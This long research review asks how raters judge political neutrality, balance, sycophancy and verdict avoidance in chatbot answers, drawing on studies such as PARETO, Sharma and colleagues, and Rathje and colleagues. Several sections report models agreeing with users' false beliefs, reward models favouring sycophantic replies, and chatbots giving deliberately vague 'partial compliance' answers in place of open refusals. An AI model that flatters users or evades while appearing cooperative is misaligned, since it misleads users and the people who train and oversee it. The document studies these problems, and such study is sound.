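In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall told models to be neutral, rather than fixing the structure of a balanced answer, and measured how people's impressions changed. The project collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Participants compared answers head to head and judged which way each one leaned, without knowing which model had written it.

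*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people, including many Democrats, thought nearly all of the models leaned left. When the models were given a short instruction to be neutral, people found their answers less slanted and higher in quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. Asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, a Google model with this instruction gave strong arguments for each side but no verdict, and ended by saying that there was no widespread consensus and that the states were divided.

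The neutral answers used "complex", "careful", "balance" and "sides" more often, and Grimmer, in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, describes them as having "more ambivalent-type terms". These words describe the issue, not the model's confidence in its facts, so this result need not conflict with Kim and colleagues' experiment, where a system lost users when it said it was unsure. The instruction also added arguments that the original answers had left out. People may have liked the extra arguments and merely tolerated the careful phrasing, or the reverse. To separate the two effects, a study would need to compare answers with the same arguments but different amounts of ambivalent wording.

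The results by party suggest another reading, that Republicans could have welcomed the change because it brought the answers closer to their own opinions, without caring about balance as such. The original answers leaned left, so a neutral instruction moved them towards Republican views. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, and Westwood and his co-authors found a modest rise in intended use among Republicans in particular. In PARETO, too, most of the gain from balancing GPT-5.4's answers came from conservatives.

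We would have better evidence that people prefer neutrality if they rated an even-handed answer above one that leans their way. Hall reports something like this in *AI's Political Architecture*, using a later round of the same project that covered models released by late summer 2025. He groups answers by whether evaluators found them slanted towards Republicans, slanted towards Democrats or not slanted. Republicans and Democrats each gave answers slanted towards their own party higher quality ratings than the other party's supporters did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated the unslanted answers much higher than either kind of slanted answer. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want a sycophantic AI that echoes their politics.

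PARETO's participants seem to contradict Hall, since each side gave its highest scores to the answer that argued its own position. Differences between the studies could explain this. Hall groups people by party, while Stray and colleagues group them by their position on the issue, and most of their participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. A Republican who favours a higher minimum wage will dislike a typical Republican answer on it, which lowers the score for "own-side" answers in Hall's figures. Hall also relies on perceived slant, but people may call an answer slanted because they think it is poor, or see no slant in it because they agree with it. His comparison didn't manipulate slant, so it shows only that people who see an answer as unslanted tend to rate it highly. PARETO measures more directly how much approval a model loses when it stops arguing the reader's side.

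Hall argues that a model should state a conclusion where the evidence is overwhelming, so he doesn't treat neutrality as a complete standard. He recalls that in February 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm. Both projects used topics chosen to avoid such cases, so high ratings for balance on the death penalty can't be generalized to questions with a clear answer.

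### More than two views

PARETO and the neutrality instruction both treat a political question as having two sides. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked how many of the views people hold appear in a model's answer. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as reasonable. The researchers used 60 questions, 15 from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's project and 45 from PRISM, and recruited 1,208 people to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party.

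Each participant wrote a short statement of their own view on three of the questions and then rated eight models' answers to each by how well the answer represented that view, from 1 to 5. They also voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who tended to agree with the same statements and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, or "mostly represented". Then

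coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. On gun control, for example, participants fell into six groups. An answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each group by its size, and by that measure the same answer gets about 0.66.

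The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted measure. Covering exactly one viewpoint on every question would score 0.169, which implies about six viewpoints per question, so a typical model covered two or three. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score only to 0.687. These models are well behind the ones in PARETO, and newer ones may do better.

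Among the seven models and 15 questions that overlapped with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's project, models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views, and an answer that includes those views can look biased by comparison. That is plausible, but seven models are too few to establish it. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

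If the explanation is right, rewarding answers for seeming neutral could make them less informative. A rater who compares a vague centrist reply with one that explains four positions may penalise the second for including a position they find extreme. Yet higher coverage isn't always better for the reader either. Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore never falls when an answer adds another perspective, although the addition may annoy other readers and makes the answer longer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring validity alongside coverage:

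validity = views in the answer that people hold or find defensible / all views in the answer

Suppose people in a reference group hold six views on a question, and an answer presents four views, three of which are among the six. Its coverage is 3/6 and its validity is 3/4. An answer that presents ten views, including five of the six, has higher coverage (5/6) but lower validity (5/10), because five of its views are ones that nobody in the group holds.

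Someone still has to decide which views to include. Stray and colleagues suggest that an answer with room for k positions should represent any view shared by at least 1/k of the population. With room for four positions, a quarter of the population would be enough. The 5% with a mixed view on gun control would be guaranteed inclusion only in an answer that set out 20 positions, far more than fit into 150 words. The rule is also based on how many people hold a view, regardless of the evidence for it, so a popular falsehood would qualify. That is easier to accept for the value disputes in PARETO than for a question about what a policy has done.

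## Do raters call an answer balanced because it agrees with them?

Much of the evidence that people like balance depends on their own reports of how slanted an answer seems. Those reports are useful only if they describe the text rather than the rater's own views. An opponent of gun control might see an argument against it as plain fact and a fair account of the debate as biased. If many raters do this, they call an answer balanced partly because it agrees with them, and a company that rewards answers for seeming balanced will train its model to agree with its raters.

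### Agreement and neutrality as rival explanations

A rater with firm views might read three answers of similar quality, one arguing the rater's side, one setting out both sides and one arguing the opposing side. If only agreement matters, the rater will score the answer on their own side highest, the balanced answer next and the opposing answer lowest. If the rater values neutrality for its own sake, the balanced answer will score highest. That should be true of committed partisans and of people who hardly care about the issue.

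Both motives can operate at once, and a simple formula can combine them:

score = q + a × agreement + n × neutrality

Agreement is 1 for the own-side answer, 0 for the balanced one and −1 for the opposing one. Neutrality is 1 for the balanced answer and 0 for the other two. The rater therefore gives the own-side answer q + a, the balanced answer q + n and the opposing answer q − a. If n is zero, the balanced answer scores halfway between the one-sided ones. If n is positive but smaller than a, the balanced answer scores above that midpoint but below the own-side answer.

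The formula also applies when people rate fairness instead of quality. If someone judged fairness purely from the text, a would be zero.

### Agreement with the user in ordinary preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues estimated how much agreeing with the user made an answer more likely to be preferred in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest of the 23 features they studied, but even the strongest raised an answer's chance of being preferred only from 50% to about 56% in an otherwise even pair. Matching the user stayed near the top when they left out a sixth of the data at a time or excluded other features from the analysis, though an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

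This comparison probably makes agreement look stronger relative to truthfulness than it is. The estimate for agreement combines two features, while the estimate for truthfulness uses only one. GPT-4 could also judge agreement by reading the conversation, but it had to know the facts to judge truthfulness. Its truthfulness labels therefore probably contain more of the errors that make an effect look smaller.

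Like the supported stances in Li and colleagues' analysis, the agreement feature covers more than opinions, because GPT-4 had to pick the answer that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs".

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test in which agreeing with the user means endorsing a false claim. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that going out in the cold with wet hair gives you a cold, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comments. They compared three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argues for the misconception. To make the sycophantic replies persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best.

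Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it favored the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. These were the misconceptions Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. The 95% figure may reflect detail as much as agreement, because the bare correction gave no reasons.

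Five crowd workers also compared each sycophantic reply with the explained correction, without access to the internet. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so those who chose the sycophantic reply may have been persuaded by a false argument they couldn't check, as Wen and colleagues' raters were, rather than flattered.

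Training on such preferences had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise an argument because the user liked it, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Agreement was one of the features that raised an answer's score, and the others could outweigh it.

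### Chatbots that agree or disagree on purpose

Researchers need raters who have their own views to find out how agreement affects ratings. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive it. Two sets of experiments do evaluate this.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot that validated their views, one with a chatbot that questioned their views and tried to open them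 to other perspectives, and one with a chatbot that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

People preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to interact with them over the disagreeing ones. They also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. It was reasonable to see the disagreeing chatbots as biased, since the researchers had told them to push against whatever the participant believed. But the agreeing chatbots were biased too, because they had been told to take the participant's side. In the formula, a is well above zero even when people are judging bias.

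In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. If enjoyment affects ratings, a balanced answer might regain some approval by acknowledging why the reader's concern is reasonable, without leaving out the other side's evidence. Rathje and colleagues didn't test this, because none of their chatbots had instructions to set out both sides. Their paper was still an unreviewed preprint when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026.

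Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts instead of politics in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of their three experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged that the poster was wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version GPT-4o had rewritten to agree with the forum. One of these experiments also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or condemned what they had done.

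This table shows how much higher people's answers were, on seven-point scales, when the AI agreed with them:

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Willingness to use it again | Belief that they were in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 |

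Agreement changed what people believed about themselves much more than it changed their ratings. In the live chats, it raised the quality rating by 9%, which implies that the disagreeing chatbot still averaged about 5 out of 7 after telling people for eight rounds that they had behaved badly. The half-point gain from agreement is still enough to matter in training, since a reward model learns from any consistent difference.

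Participants often described the agreeing AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". But in the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they described the disagreeing AI this way about as often. Stanford University (2026) takes this as a sign that users couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. That may be right, but someone can notice that a reply takes their side and believe they deserve the support.

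Rathje and colleagues' participants called disagreement biased, while Cheng and colleagues' participants apparently didn't. The method may explain part of the difference, because counting mentions of objectivity in written comments is a blunter measure than asking people how biased a chatbot was. The subject probably matters too. People are used to accusing political opponents of bias, but they can't as easily dismiss a stranger's verdict on a family quarrel that way, and they may even want an outsider's criticism. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a published reply to a critic in which Cheng and colleagues point out that users treat a single AI system as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a source of neutral opinion. A rater looking for a neutral opinion may well tolerate more disagreement than one looking for support.

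In the experiment that varied the stated source, Cheng and colleagues also asked how objective the adviser seemed. When people thought the adviser was objective, its agreement did more to convince them that they were right and to make them less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that believing AI is objective makes flattery more harmful. However, they measured this belief after people had read the reply, so the effect could run the other way, since people convinced by the reply would have good reason to call its source objective.

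None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, because participants often read "neutral" replies as implicit agreement. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly may take any answer other than yes as approval. In personal disputes, raters may therefore give a noncommittal answer some of the credit they give agreement.

### Why a neutral report can look hostile

Partisans reading about politics can make the opposite mistake. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) described what psychologists now call the hostile media effect, in which people on both sides of a dispute see the same report as slanted against them.

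Researchers showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Christian militiamen had entered the camps after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, and the coverage dealt with how much responsibility Israel bore. The researchers recruited some students from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli campus associations to ensure that the sample included committed partisans. The students mostly watched in mixed groups, so people on both sides saw the same programmes.

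| Average judgement | Pro-Israeli students (68) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab students (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall slant (1 = against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn more against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

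Vallone and colleagues had no objective measure of how fair the coverage was. The neutral students' average ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but the neutral students who knew more about the conflict were midway between the two partisan groups. The same programmes can't have been slanted both for and against Israel, so at least one side's ratings reflect the raters and not just the coverage.

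Vallone and colleagues found evidence of two causes. One is a difference in standards. Someone who thinks nearly all the evidence favours one side will find an even split unfair, even if they describe the report accurately. The other is a difference in perception or memory, since the two groups disagreed about how many of the references were favourable. The two sides still differed in how biased they found the coverage after the researchers adjusted for what partisans thought the programmes contained, so this disagreement did not explain everything.

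This implies that each side will complain that a balanced answer on gun control favours the other. Giving the two sides equal space won't prevent this, because partisans who apply different standards to the two sides object to equal space itself. A partisan will see an answer that leans their way as the fairest. The agreement explanation therefore predicts hostile media perceptions when people judge fairness.

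People who feel well informed should also complain most about bias. Within both partisan groups, students who rated their own knowledge higher saw more bias against their side. They were usually more emotionally involved as well, so the study can't fully separate the effects of knowledge and involvement. Better-informed raters chosen to catch factual errors may therefore also be quicker to call a fair answer slanted when the question is contested.

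The effect depends on people having strong feelings about the issue. In a telephone survey three days before the 1980 US presidential election, Vallone and colleagues found that 66% of 160 registered voters thought the media had been fair. Of those who thought it had favoured someone, 89% said the bias was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed articles about the campaign to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. Few of these participants felt strongly about either man, and they showed no general tendency to see the articles as biased against their own candidate.

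### How people can favour their own side and still approve of balance

PARETO's approval scores for own-side, balanced and opposing answers allow a rough estimate of both weights in the formula. Conservatives gave these answers 0.74, 0.68 and 0.47, and liberals gave them 0.75, 0.69 and 0.48. For both groups, a is about 0.135 and n is about 0.075. If raters cared only about agreement, the balanced answer would score around 0.61, but both groups scored it higher. They still scored it below the own-side answer, which a preference for neutrality alone wouldn't explain.

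The value of n includes everything that made the balanced answer do better than halfway, and a preference for neutrality is only one possible cause. Many people may just want to see their own view represented, which a balanced answer does and an argument for the other side doesn't. They would give much the same three scores even if they didn't care whether the other side was represented. Participants' comments praising answers for being impartial are better evidence that some people do care.

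The approval scores are hard to reconcile with a strong hostile media effect across the whole sample. Many of PARETO's participants may have had only weak opinions, and so been more like the voters in the telephone survey than the members of Stanford's campus associations. Vallone and colleagues' students suspected the news editors of personally favouring the other side, and people may also be slower to suspect a machine of this. This is a guess, and Rathje and colleagues' participants did call a chatbot biased when it argued with them.

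The same average can also come from two different patterns. Every rater might mildly prefer their own side, or most might be content with balance while a few strongly resent it. The telephone survey fits the second pattern, as does conservatives' unusually large drop in approval for balanced answers on abortion. Developers who measured only the average might conclude that balance barely lowers approval, and miss the people who feel most strongly about the issue.

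Rathje and colleagues' result is another reason to doubt Hall's finding on unslanted answers, since some of the answers that people saw as unslanted may have favored their own side. PARETO avoids this problem because the researchers, rather than the raters, decided which answers were balanced.

Developers who do ask raters about fairness can learn more by comparing ratings from opposing sides. Raters who call an answer unbiased may only mean that they agree with it, but if both sides call it unbiased, they can't both be doing so because it argues for their side. The answer could still be so vague that each side reads its own view into it, as people did with the neutral replies about their personal conflicts.

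## Is balance rewarded even when the question goes unanswered?

A reply on the minimum wage can seem equally fair to supporters and opponents without answering whether the wage should rise. If the suspicion about fence-sitting is right, raters reward such a reply for its balance and don't penalize it for leaving the question unanswered. To test this, researchers would need replies that vary independently in whether they present both sides and whether they answer the question.

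### Four replies to the same question

Suppose a user asks "Should the minimum wage be raised?" and wants a recommendation. These invented replies are all 36 or 37 words long and contain no expressions of doubt:

| | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes. Many full-time workers can't cover rent and food on the lowest wage, and a higher floor would raise their pay directly. Higher pay also gives people a reason to stay, which cuts the cost of hiring. | Yes, by a moderate amount. Many full-time workers can't cover rent and food on the lowest wage. A steep rise could cost jobs where local pay is low, but a moderate one avoids most of that risk. |
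| No verdict | Supporters of a rise argue that many full-time workers can't cover rent and food on the lowest wage. They add that higher pay gives people a reason to stay, which cuts the cost of hiring replacements. | Supporters of a rise argue that many full-time workers can't cover rent and food on the lowest wage. Opponents reply that a steep rise could cost jobs where local pay is low. People weigh these concerns differently. |

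The claim is about the bottom row. If raters who wanted a recommendation score the both-sides reply there higher than the one-sided reply, they are rewarding balance without an answer. If they score the two equally or prefer the one-sided reply, the claim is false.

Even if raters reward balance in replies that give no verdict, training on their ratings needn't teach a model to avoid conclusions. Suppose replies without a verdict score 0.45 when they aren't balanced and 0.55 when they are, while replies with a verdict score 0.60 and 0.70. Balance adds 0.10 with or without a verdict, but a verdict adds 0.15 to either kind of reply, so a model trained on these scores would learn to set out both sides and then reach a conclusion. It would learn to avoid conclusions only if balanced replies scored at least as well without a verdict as with one.

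A fair test would need further controls. Opponents of a rise will dislike any "yes", so the researchers would also need versions that argue for "no". A verdict also adds a claim that could be wrong, such as the one about moderate rises, so the researchers would have to check that the replies are equally accurate. The raters should ask their own questions and say beforehand whether they want a recommendation or an overview, because the both-sides reply without a verdict fully answers someone who wanted an overview. They should score each reply before saying whether it answered the question, since looking for a fault can change the score.

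None of the experiments described so far covers all four replies. PARETO compares replies in opposite corners of the table: advocacy for one side, and both sides without a verdict. In an evenly split pool, the both-sides answers led by about 0.075. That lead combines two effects:

0.075 = gain from adding the other side − loss from dropping the verdict

Adding the other side is worth 0.075 if dropping the verdict has no effect, and 0.125 if dropping it loses 0.05. But dropping the verdict could also be a gain, because half the pool disagrees with any verdict and may prefer an answer without it. If that gain were 0.075, adding the other side would be worth nothing. PARETO can't separate these possibilities, and its participants never said whether an answer had dealt with the question. PRISM's penalty for declining to give a personal view suggests that dropping a verdict does count against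 an answer.

### Listeners who miss a dodge

Raters can penalise a missing answer only if they notice it is missing. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four studies on whether people notice when a speaker answers a different question. Rogers and Norton staged a political debate in which a speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, and they changed only the question before it. Some people heard a question about health care, others one about illegal drug use, and in one study a third group heard one about the War on Terror.

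Listeners then picked which of four questions they had heard, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In two of the studies, they also rated how much they trusted and liked the speaker, and how honest and capable he seemed. The last column shows the average of these ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Study | Topic of the question | Delivery | Listeners who recalled the question | Rating of the speaker |
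|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 people, audio | Health care | Fluent | 82% | 3.46 |
| 243 people, audio | Illegal drugs | Fluent | 54% | 3.28 |
| 243 people, audio | War on Terror | Fluent | 70% | 2.75 |
| 275 people, video | Health care | Fluent | 84% | 3.31 |
| 275 people, video | Illegal drugs | Fluent | 67% | 3.24 |
| 275 people, video | Health care | Halting | 84% | 2.78 |

Answering a question about drugs with a speech on health care did not significantly lower the speaker's ratings in either study. He lost about half a point when he answered the question he was asked but with pauses and "um"s. These listeners penalised hesitation more than a fluent answer to the wrong question, which fits the evidence that raters respond to how assured an answer sounds.

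Rogers and Norton also found two ways to help listeners notice when a question goes unanswered. In a study of 333 people, 39% of those given no special instructions recalled the question about drugs. The figure was 69% among people told to watch whether the speakers answered their questions, and 25% among people told to watch how they felt about the speakers. In a study of 288 people, keeping the question on the screen during the answer raised recall from 39% to 88%.

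Rogers and Norton argue that listeners are busy forming an impression of the speaker, so they miss the dodge and don't rate him lower for it. Their data only partly support the link between missing the dodge and rating him no lower. Among people who heard the question about drugs, those who recalled it rated the speaker about the same as those who didn't (a correlation of 0.08). Among those who heard the question about the War on Terror, people who recalled it rated him clearly lower (−0.49). Some listeners may have noticed the smaller dodge, on drugs, and not minded. Others may have remembered the question without realising that the answer didn't address it. The two studies that improved recall can't settle this, because they didn't measure ratings of the speaker.

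Someone judging a chatbot can usually reread the reply and has the question on the screen, as in the condition where recall reached 88%. When 48 other people read the speaker's answer as text, 94% matched it to the question about health care. This suggests that raters would notice if a chatbot answered a question about drugs with a paragraph on health insurance.

A both-sides reply without a verdict is much harder to notice. It gives relevant considerations about the minimum wage, but answers "What do people argue?" instead of "Should it rise?" A rater could remember the question perfectly and still miss that the reply answered a different one. The person who typed the question is probably more likely to notice than a paid annotator working through other people's prompts. Rogers and Norton make a similar point about their own work, which tested an audience rather than the person asking.

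### Distrust of people who won't take sides

Speakers who openly decline to take a side run a different risk. In eleven experiments with 4,383 participants, *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) found that observers often suspected such people of hiding an opinion. Someone who declined to discuss gun control or abortion seemed conservative in front of a liberal audience and liberal in front of a conservative one.

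In one experiment, 600 Americans stated their view on gun ownership and learned that an anonymous partner agreed, disagreed or had declined to take a side. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust averaged 5.27 for partners who agreed, 5.07 for those who disagreed and 4.20 for those who declined. In another experiment, 402 people chose a partner for a game played for real money, and 61% chose someone who openly disagreed with them over someone who had declined to take a side.

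Trust here means how sincere, trustworthy and honest someone seems, and people who disagree with you to your face show some honesty by doing so. Low trust didn't always affect behaviour. In the experiment with 600 people, 90% cooperated with a partner who agreed with them, 73% with one who disagreed and 71% with one who declined to answer. The difference between the last two was not significant.

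The reason for declining matters too. Silver and Shaw had 548 people imagine that a new acquaintance at a gathering gave one of five responses on gun control:

| What the acquaintance says | Trust (1–7) | Seems informed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the participant's view | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Would rather not take sides | 4.46 | 4.33 |
| Would rather not take sides, and avoids politics with friends | 4.80 | 4.10 |
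| Would rather not take sides, and sees good arguments on both sides | 4.97 | 4.69 |
| Would rather not take sides, and doesn't know enough | 5.04 | 2.79 |

Participants trusted an acquaintance who declined to answer about half a point more if the acquaintance said there were good arguments on both sides, without giving any. They also thought this acquaintance was better informed than one who openly disagreed with them. This is some evidence that people reward the appearance of balance even when the question goes unanswered. But participants still trusted the acquaintance who openly disagreed significantly more. The experiment didn't include an acquaintance who weighed both sides and then reached a conclusion, so it doesn't show whether adding a conclusion would have helped.

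Admitting ignorance earned as much trust as pointing to both sides, but it made the speaker seem much less competent. An overall quality rating could combine both judgements, so raters might score an honest "I don't know enough" lower even when they believe it.

Participants mainly objected to what looked like concealment. They trusted a judge who called himself neutral on gun control more when he was about to retire (3.86) than when he was seeking re-election (3.19). In another experiment, a businesswoman running for office received a trust score of 3.04 when she declined to take a side on border security. When participants learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral, her score rose to 5.02, close to the 5.21 for an open opponent.

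Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, reports on eleven further studies in North America that also found scepticism towards people who claim neutrality. Gabrielle Adams, one of the researchers, says that others judge such people to be about as immoral as someone with the opposing view. This may be compatible with the result for the businesswoman, where confirming her neutrality removed the suspicion that she was hiding her opinion but didn't make participants trust her more than an opponent.

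It isn't clear how much of this applies to chatbots. A rater who thinks a chatbot's developer has given it a slant might read its refusal to take a side as concealment, while one who thinks it has no political opinions has no reason to suspect it of hiding one. Since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that many Americans see models as left-leaning, conservatives may be more suspicious of such refusals than liberals. Neither set of experiments tested this, because both were about how people judge other people.

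### Refusing openly or answering vaguely

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared open refusals with vague answers from a chatbot. The researchers showed 480 people in the United States requests that could be harmless or harmful, depending on the motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. Each participant read and rated eight replies, each time imagining that they had a given motive.

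GPT-4o wrote the replies in five styles: a full answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, and "partial compliance". Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that appears cooperative and never openly refuses, but is deliberately vague, ambiguous or incomplete.

People liked full answers best and bare refusals least. Evasive answers also lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again, but by less than half as much as bare refusals did. Refusals with reasons and redirections fell in between. People may have noticed that something was missing from the evasive answers, but they still preferred them to open refusals.

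Participants may have been rewarding the evasive replies for their length or for their general information on the topic, which a bare refusal such as "I can't answer that" lacks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they liked the evasion itself. The requests also concerned safety rather than disputed opinions. A vague reply to such a request leaves out details the user could act on, while a both-sides reply on the minimum wage may leave out only the conclusion.

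Zheng and colleagues found that how well a reply matched people's expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than anything else they examined, while the imagined motive explained almost none. If the same is true of contested questions, leaving out a verdict should lower ratings most among people who expected one. A user who has learned that chatbots don't take sides on abortion might not see the lack of a verdict as a fault. But participants reported the match after reading the reply, so those who liked it may have been more inclined to say it was what they expected.

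Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o score the five styles. The models often ranked evasive answers below every other style of refusal, and several ranked a bare refusal first when the motive was harmful. So a model that a company trains won't necessarily learn a human preference for evasion over refusal. For harmful requests, the difference may come from safety training that favours clear refusals, and reward models might score a vague political answer quite differently.

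### Verdict avoidance

Some researchers treat a both-sides reply without a verdict as a failure that training should remove. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call it "verdict avoidance". Such a reply is long and descriptive. It lists facts about both sides but deliberately avoids evaluating them, and it includes empty summaries, such as that the subject "remains a significant debate". They distinguish it from "encyclopedia prose", which is short and generic and avoids detectable bias by having almost no substance.

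Phan and colleagues want models to treat the two political sides alike. They give a model the same request about paired topics, such as socialism and capitalism, and have a second model check whether the two replies differ in rhetoric and framing. A model can do well on this check by answering every request with hedges and a list of views, which treats both sides equally but gives users little help.

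They therefore score helpfulness separately. When they gave models a published Anthropic instruction on even-handedness, scores for equal treatment rose and scores for helpfulness fell at roughly the same rate. A single neutrality score would have shown only the rise in equal treatment.

When training a model to be balanced, they multiply the two rewards:

reward = reward for balance × reward for substance

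A judging model first grades substance from 0 to 2. Broken replies and those that only describe the topic get 0, replies with some substance but an empty conclusion get 1, and replies with specific evidence and a real conclusion get 2. The reward for substance is multiplied by the reward for balance, so a perfectly balanced reply with no substance earns nothing. If the two were added, that reply would still earn the full reward for balance.

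The judge can give full marks to a reply that weighs competing considerations and reaches a qualified verdict, as long as it commits to that verdict. "A moderate rise, unless you think no pay gain is worth a lost job" would qualify, but "People weigh these concerns differently" would not.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on roughly 1,000 prompts. Its score for equal treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. By these measures, a model can become more even-handed without becoming less helpful.

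Language models did the scoring, however, using rules the researchers wrote. The rules are evidence that the researchers worry about answers that avoid a verdict, but they can't show whether human raters reward such answers. PARETO suggests that people can be much more generous than these models. The models would probably give PARETO's balanced answers at most 1 for substance, yet those answers had the highest approval in an evenly split pool.

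Part of this disagreement comes from differences in the prompts. Phan and colleagues measure helpfulness by asking models to argue for or against a topic, and a two-sided essay is a poor response to someone who wants the case against capitalism. A both-sides reply better suits someone who asks whether capitalism is a good system, because they haven't asked for a one-sided case.

### When a reply should withhold its verdict

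A rule that chatbots must always give a verdict would be wrong for some questions. On the value question in the minimum-wage dispute, a chatbot's verdict would only show how it weighs pay against jobs, and the user may have no reason to share its priorities. The Anthropic instruction, written for Claude Opus 4.7, allows the model to withhold its opinions on political topics that are still under debate, as a person might in a professional setting, and to give a fair and accurate overview instead.

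The case for restraint is also stronger for chatbots than for most professionals, because a widely used model with a consistent preference could push millions of people in the same direction, far more than the classroom a teacher may influence by revealing how she votes. Phan and colleagues cite a study of 935 voters in which short conversations with language models reduced stated support for Donald Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters.

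A reply without a verdict can still have this influence. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that was well received but included controversial claims. Mentioning the reception last leaves a better impression than mentioning the claims last, although the facts are the same. A reply that withholds its verdict but arranges the evidence to favour one side may be worse than an open opinion, because the reader has less warning. The argument for withholding a verdict therefore depends on the rest of the reply being even-handed.

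A conditional verdict avoids much of the problem because it leaves the choice of values to the user. Raters on both sides might like it, since it doesn't reject either side's view, but none of the experiments described here included such a reply.

A model that withholds its verdict can say so and explain why. Silver and Shaw's participants trusted some explained refusals more than a bare one, and Zheng and colleagues' participants rated refusals with reasons above those without. Saying "I'll set out the arguments, but which matters more is for you to decide" is more honest than giving a vague reply, because the user knows what is missing. Raters may still prefer the vague reply, as they did in the study of safety requests. If they do, training on their ratings would favour the less honest option.

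Settled facts, such as human-caused climate change, need a different test, because giving both sides equal space would be false balance. Phan and colleagues list false balance as a technique of political bias. They also list "weaponized nuance", in which a writer appeals to complexity only when the evidence points to an inconvenient conclusion. For example, a model might describe the research on gun control as complicated but present the research on immigration without qualification.

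The four-reply comparison can't work for settled facts, because it requires the replies to be equally accurate. A fairer comparison would use two replies that both mention the public dispute, but only one would report that nearly all climate scientists agree. Researchers would then need to ask raters what they believe scientists think, as well as how much they like the reply, because a rater misled into thinking that scientists are evenly split could still give the reply a high score for fairness.

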